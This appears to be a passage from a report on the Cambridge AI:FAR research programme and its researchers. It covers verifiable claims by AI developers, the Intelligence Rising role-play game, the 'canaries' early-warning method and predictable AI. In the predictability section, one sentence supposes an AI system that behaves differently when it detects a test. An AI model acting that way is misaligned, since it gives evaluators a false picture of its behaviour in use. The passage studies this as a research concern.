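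Money alone would not fix this quickly, because an independent expert may need years to become senior enough to be invited. But Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has sat on funding review panels, says many people already well placed still struggle to pay for their own time or for assistants. Funders get excited more easily about conspicuous work, such as *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. He thinks even small donors could do a lot of good by paying people to attend regularly.

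He has an interest in this conclusion, since AI:FAR does the kind of work that he wants donors to support, but his account of the incentives is convincing. A company knows what it would gain from a favourable standard and will pay an employee to pursue one, whereas the benefit of a stricter standard is spread across millions of people who will never hear of the committee. A donor would have difficulty telling whether an expert's attendance changed anything, because committees usually publish the final text without recording who persuaded them to reject a worse one. Ó hÉigeartaigh concedes that funders find such work much harder to assess.

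## Who else has worked in the programme, and on what?

Five researchers besides Ó hÉigeartaigh did most of AI:FAR's best-documented work: Haydn Belfield, Shahar Avin, Jess Whittlestone, John Burden and José Hernández-Orallo. Alexa Hagerty and Matthijs Maas also contributed in its early years. They often wrote together. For example, Belfield, Hernández-Orallo, Maas, Whittlestone and Ó hÉigeartaigh jointly answered a European Commission consultation on AI. Of the seven, only Avin is on the Institute for Technology and Humanity's May 2026 list of academic staff, though at least one of the others probably still works at Cambridge.

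### Haydn Belfield and checks on developers

Before joining CSER, Belfield was the first development director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence to find the best ways to help others, and then worked for several Labour MPs. In CSER's *Meet researcher Haydn Belfield*, he said the campaigns he worked on, including the 2015 general election, went "pretty disastrously for Labour". In 2016 CSER advertised for an academic project manager with experience of policy, fundraising and research. He started in January 2017, according to the University of Oxford's *Haydn Belfield*.

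Haydn Belfield helped run CSER and was also a research associate there. The centre tripled in size during his first five years, and according to CSER's page on him, he has advised the British, American and Singaporean governments. Most of his research was on AI and security. He and Christian Ruhl urged policymakers to be wary of claims about new "arms races", which fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument about China. He also wrote with Shin-Shin Hua about competition law, which matters because companies that agree to delay a risky product could be accused of acting as a cartel.

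His most prominent work for AI:FAR is *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report with 59 authors from about 30 organisations. It addresses the problem that AI companies had adopted ethical principles but outsiders had little way to tell whether they followed them. The report argues that developers should make "verifiable claims", meaning statements that evidence can support or undermine. For example, "We take privacy seriously" is too vague to check, so it would be much better for a company to report the results of an outside team's two-week attempt to extract personal data from its model.

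The report proposes ten mechanisms for producing such evidence:

| Mechanism | How it would help |
|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Outsiders assess a developer's claims, so nobody has to rely on its own assessment |
| Red teaming | People deliberately attack or misuse a system to find its weaknesses |
| Bias and safety bounties | Developers reward people who find and report flaws |
| Incident sharing | Developers disclose what went wrong, so that others can learn from it |
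| Audit trails | Records of a system's development and use let investigators trace an accident |
| Interpretability research | A better understanding of how a system works helps auditors judge its risks |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Technical safeguards back up promises about personal data |
| Secure hardware | Security features in chips support claims about privacy and security |
| Precise measurement of computing power | Outsiders can compare how much computing different projects use |
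| Computing power for academics | University researchers can test claims about large systems themselves |

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* had five lead authors, including Avin and Belfield, and several of their co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google or Intel. People inside the companies know which checks are practical, but they also have reason to prefer voluntary ones. Most of the recommendations ask developers to try or share something, rather than asking governments to compel them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* acknowledged that checking companies' claims would not be enough, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to align companies' incentives with the public interest.

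Avin, Belfield and ten others followed it with a shorter peer-reviewed paper, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*. Red teaming has since become routine at the largest developers. Independent auditing is less established, because an auditor usually needs the company's permission to see anything important. Avin and Belfield also worked on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which discusses the idea that governments could use computing hardware to oversee AI.

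Belfield has probably left the Cambridge staff. The University of Cambridge's *Haydn Belfield* still lists him as a research fellow at CFI, but it dates from about 2023, and he is not on ITH's May 2026 list of all its people. His Oxford profile describes him as a doctoral candidate in international relations. It is unclear where he works now.

### Shahar Avin and the AI race game

At CSER, Avin worked with researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University to design *Intelligence Rising*, a role-play game about how AI might develop. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox first described the game in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (2020), after developing it for two years and testing it at more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants each.

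In a typical game, teams of players act as the leaders of governments or AI companies. Each round, a team decides which research to pursue and what else to do, such as negotiating with a rival or spying on it. The facilitators then work out the consequences and describe how the world has changed before the next round. A company might rush out a powerful system in one round and find in the next that a government wants to take control of it.

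CSER's *Intelligence Rising* describes five versions of the game, including an educational board game and a free-form role-play for senior decision-makers. The designers wanted these decision-makers to test their assumptions about AI before having to act on them.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. They reported several recurring patterns:

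- Races between teams were destabilising.
- International co-operation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks. Teams often reached agreements, but had trouble making them robust.
- The interests of companies and governments were hard to reconcile.
- Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

These findings are the facilitators' impressions, not the results of an experiment. Three of the four authors had also written the first paper on the game, so the same people helped set the rules, judged the consequences of the players' choices and interpreted the results. If the rules make a hurried system more likely to cause a disaster, racing will look dangerous however the players behave. A game about competing teams also partly assumes the race whose existence Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes.

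The players' behaviour is more informative. If players still race just after being told that racing is dangerous, knowing the danger may not be enough to prevent it. Even this is uncertain, because players may take risks for excitement, and they face no real political or business losses if the game goes badly. The game is probably better for training than for forecasting. A civil servant who has watched an agreement collapse because nobody could check compliance may ask about verification earlier next time.

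Outside the university, a charity called Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen the game since 2022. The journal *Futures* published the study in February 2025. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* describes *Science 2030*, a newer game from the charity about the use of AI in science over the next five years. The charity presents it with people from Google DeepMind and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Labocine's *Intelligence Rising* (2026) lists a documentary with the same name as Avin's game, in which Yuval Harari and leaders from the EU, China and the United States take part in a war game on AI. The shared name suggests, but does not prove, that the war game is Avin's.

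### Jess Whittlestone and early warnings

Whittlestone, a senior research fellow at CFI until 2021, worked with Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, on how to spot major changes in AI before they happen.

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) thought that the usual surveys, which asked experts when AI would reach some milestone, were a poor guide. The experts disagreed by decades, the questions were often ambiguous, and few respondents had any training in forecasting. The answers also did not reveal why people disagreed or what would change their minds. A government that learns only that estimates range from 2035 to 2100 does not know what to watch for this year.

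Their alternative is to look for "canaries", named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. Experts first list the milestones on the way to some event, then diagram how the milestones depend on one another. Finally, they pick out as canaries the milestones that many others depend on, because reaching one of those could lead to rapid progress in several areas.

One of the paper's two illustrations concerns language models that could harm democracy. A simplified version, with invented milestones, shows how the method works. Suppose the event is an automated propaganda campaign that can shift an election. The experts list five milestones:

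1. A model can write fluently in a country's main language.
2. It can remember what a particular person has told it.
3. It can tailor arguments to that person's views.
4. It can keep up a believable false identity for months.
5. It can run many accounts without human help.

The experts then decide that three of the other milestones depend on reliable memory: tailoring arguments, keeping up an identity and running many accounts. Fluent writing directly enables only the tailoring, so memory is the canary. Officials would track research on memory closely and could start preparing rules for political advertising once memory improved, without waiting for the first campaign.

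Cremer and Whittlestone also wanted the public to have a say at that point, through methods such as citizens' juries. Experts would identify what to discuss, and a wider group would help decide what to do about it. This division makes sense because an engineer may be good at judging whether memory will improve but has no special authority on how elections should work.

The method depends on capabilities arriving in a sequence that the experts have predicted correctly. If a new generation of models improves at memory, persuasion and planning all at once, the warning sign appears at the same time as the danger. This objection has become more serious since 2021, because developers have improved many abilities together by training larger general-purpose models. The method may still work better for social effects than for capabilities, since a company can release a model months or years before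 people use it widely in elections.

The authors called their method a prototype. They had tried it in an earlier workshop paper, *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), on AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Open Book Publishers reissued the 2021 paper as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* in September 2024. There is little sign that any government has adopted the method.

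Whittlestone went on to lead AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that advises government on extreme risks.

### Burden, Hernández-Orallo and predictable AI

John Burden and José Hernández-Orallo study how to measure what AI systems can do. Hernández-Orallo is a professor at the Universitat Politècnica de València in Spain and a senior research fellow at CFI, so he is better described as an associate of AI:FAR than as Cambridge staff. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, one of their early papers together, examined how a system's safety relates to its capability, generality and how much control people have over it.

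They then wrote *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. The paper argues that researchers should pay less attention to how well a system performs on average and more to whether people can predict when it will fail. It illustrates this with six systems for driving cars. All six have the same average success rate, 62.5%, but they fail in different conditions. System A's success depends on how winding the road is, B's on how foggy it is, and C's and D's on both. For E and F, any pattern is much more complicated, if there is one.

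A simple formula is enough to predict system A. If *w* measures how winding a road is, the chance of success is roughly

*p(w)* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bw*)))

where *a* and *b* are numbers estimated from past trips. If *b* is negative, the chance of success falls as roads become more winding. Suppose that A nearly always succeeds on the straightest five-eighths of roads and nearly always fails on the rest. A passenger who knows this can take the car on straight roads and the train elsewhere, and will almost never have a failed trip. If F fails on a random three-eighths of trips, its average is the same, but the passenger can do nothing to avoid the failures.

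The same approach works for language models. A company could train a second, smaller system to predict from the wording of a request whether a chatbot will answer it correctly, and send the request to a person if the chatbot is likely to get it wrong. The predictor is separate from the chatbot and can run before it, so the company does not have to rely on the chatbot's own confidence. This suits general-purpose systems well, because nobody can fully specify what they should do, and they can be useful without working on every input.

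The paper's stronger claim is that predictability should take priority over performance. This is much harder to accept than preferring the more predictable of two equally good systems, because it implies that a hospital should choose a scanner that predictably misses half of all tumours of a certain kind over one that misses 1% at random. How much performance is worth giving up depends on whether users have an alternative when the system is likely to fail, since the passenger can take the train but a patient may have no other scanner.

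Predictors also learn from past results, so they may fail when conditions change. A system that behaves differently when it detects a test would be especially hard to predict, because its test results would be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

The main successor is *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Burden and Hernández-Orallo. They rated tasks on 18 scales for demands such as knowledge or particular kinds of reasoning, then tested 15 language models and used the results to predict which new tasks each model would get right. The same scales can describe very different tasks, so this work goes beyond the earlier paper's driving example. Pacchiardi is now an assistant research professor at CFI, so this line of research has continued at Cambridge.

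Burden co-directs the Kinds of Intelligence programme at CFI, not AI:FAR, according to the Centre for Human-Inspired AI's profile of him, *John Burden*. The profile, which was online in February 2026, also lists a post at CSER on a project called Solid Foundations.

### Alexa Hagerty and Matthijs Maas

Hagerty worked more on present uses of AI than on future systems. For six months she ran small discussions, readings and workshops on responsible innovation for people in industry, ending with a panel on 17 June 2020. She also led AI:FAR's project on emotion recognition.

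Maas studies law and governance, and CSER lists two of his papers among AI:FAR's notable work. *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* is about how regulation should respond to the social changes a technology brings. *Paths Untaken* is about technologies that people could have developed but chose not to. It is relevant to the debate about racing to build AI, because if countries have often shown such restraint, it is harder to claim that nobody could slow AI down.

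### Who is still there

CFI's list of AI:FAR's people mixes current staff, former staff and associates. Only six of its fourteen names are on ITH's May 2026 list of academic staff: Ó hÉigeartaigh, Stephen Cave, Eleanor Drage, Jonnie Penn, Beryl Pong and Apolline Taillandier. But ITH's list is probably incomplete, since it includes only two people from CSER (Avin and the centre's director). Absence from it is only weak evidence that someone has left.

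| Researcher | Most likely status in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Avin | Current staff, CSER | ITH's list |
| Burden | Current staff, CFI and CSER | February 2026 profile, though ITH omits him |
| Hernández-Orallo | Associate | Main post in Valencia |
| Maas | Associate | CFI calls him an associate fellow |
| Belfield | Former staff | Missing from ITH's list of all its people |
| Whittlestone | Former staff | CFI gives her dates as 2018–2021 |
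| Hagerty | Probably former staff | Missing from both CFI's list and ITH's academic staff |

The known moves do not show much of a pattern. Whittlestone went to a think tank. Maas went to the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation whose director, Christoph Winter, now also has a post at CFI. Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role* reported that Henry Shevlin, a philosopher on CFI's list, would join the company in May 2026 to work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for AGI. All three stayed in work on AI and its effects. Only one moved to a developer, which is not enough to show that AI:FAR is losing its researchers to the companies it studies.
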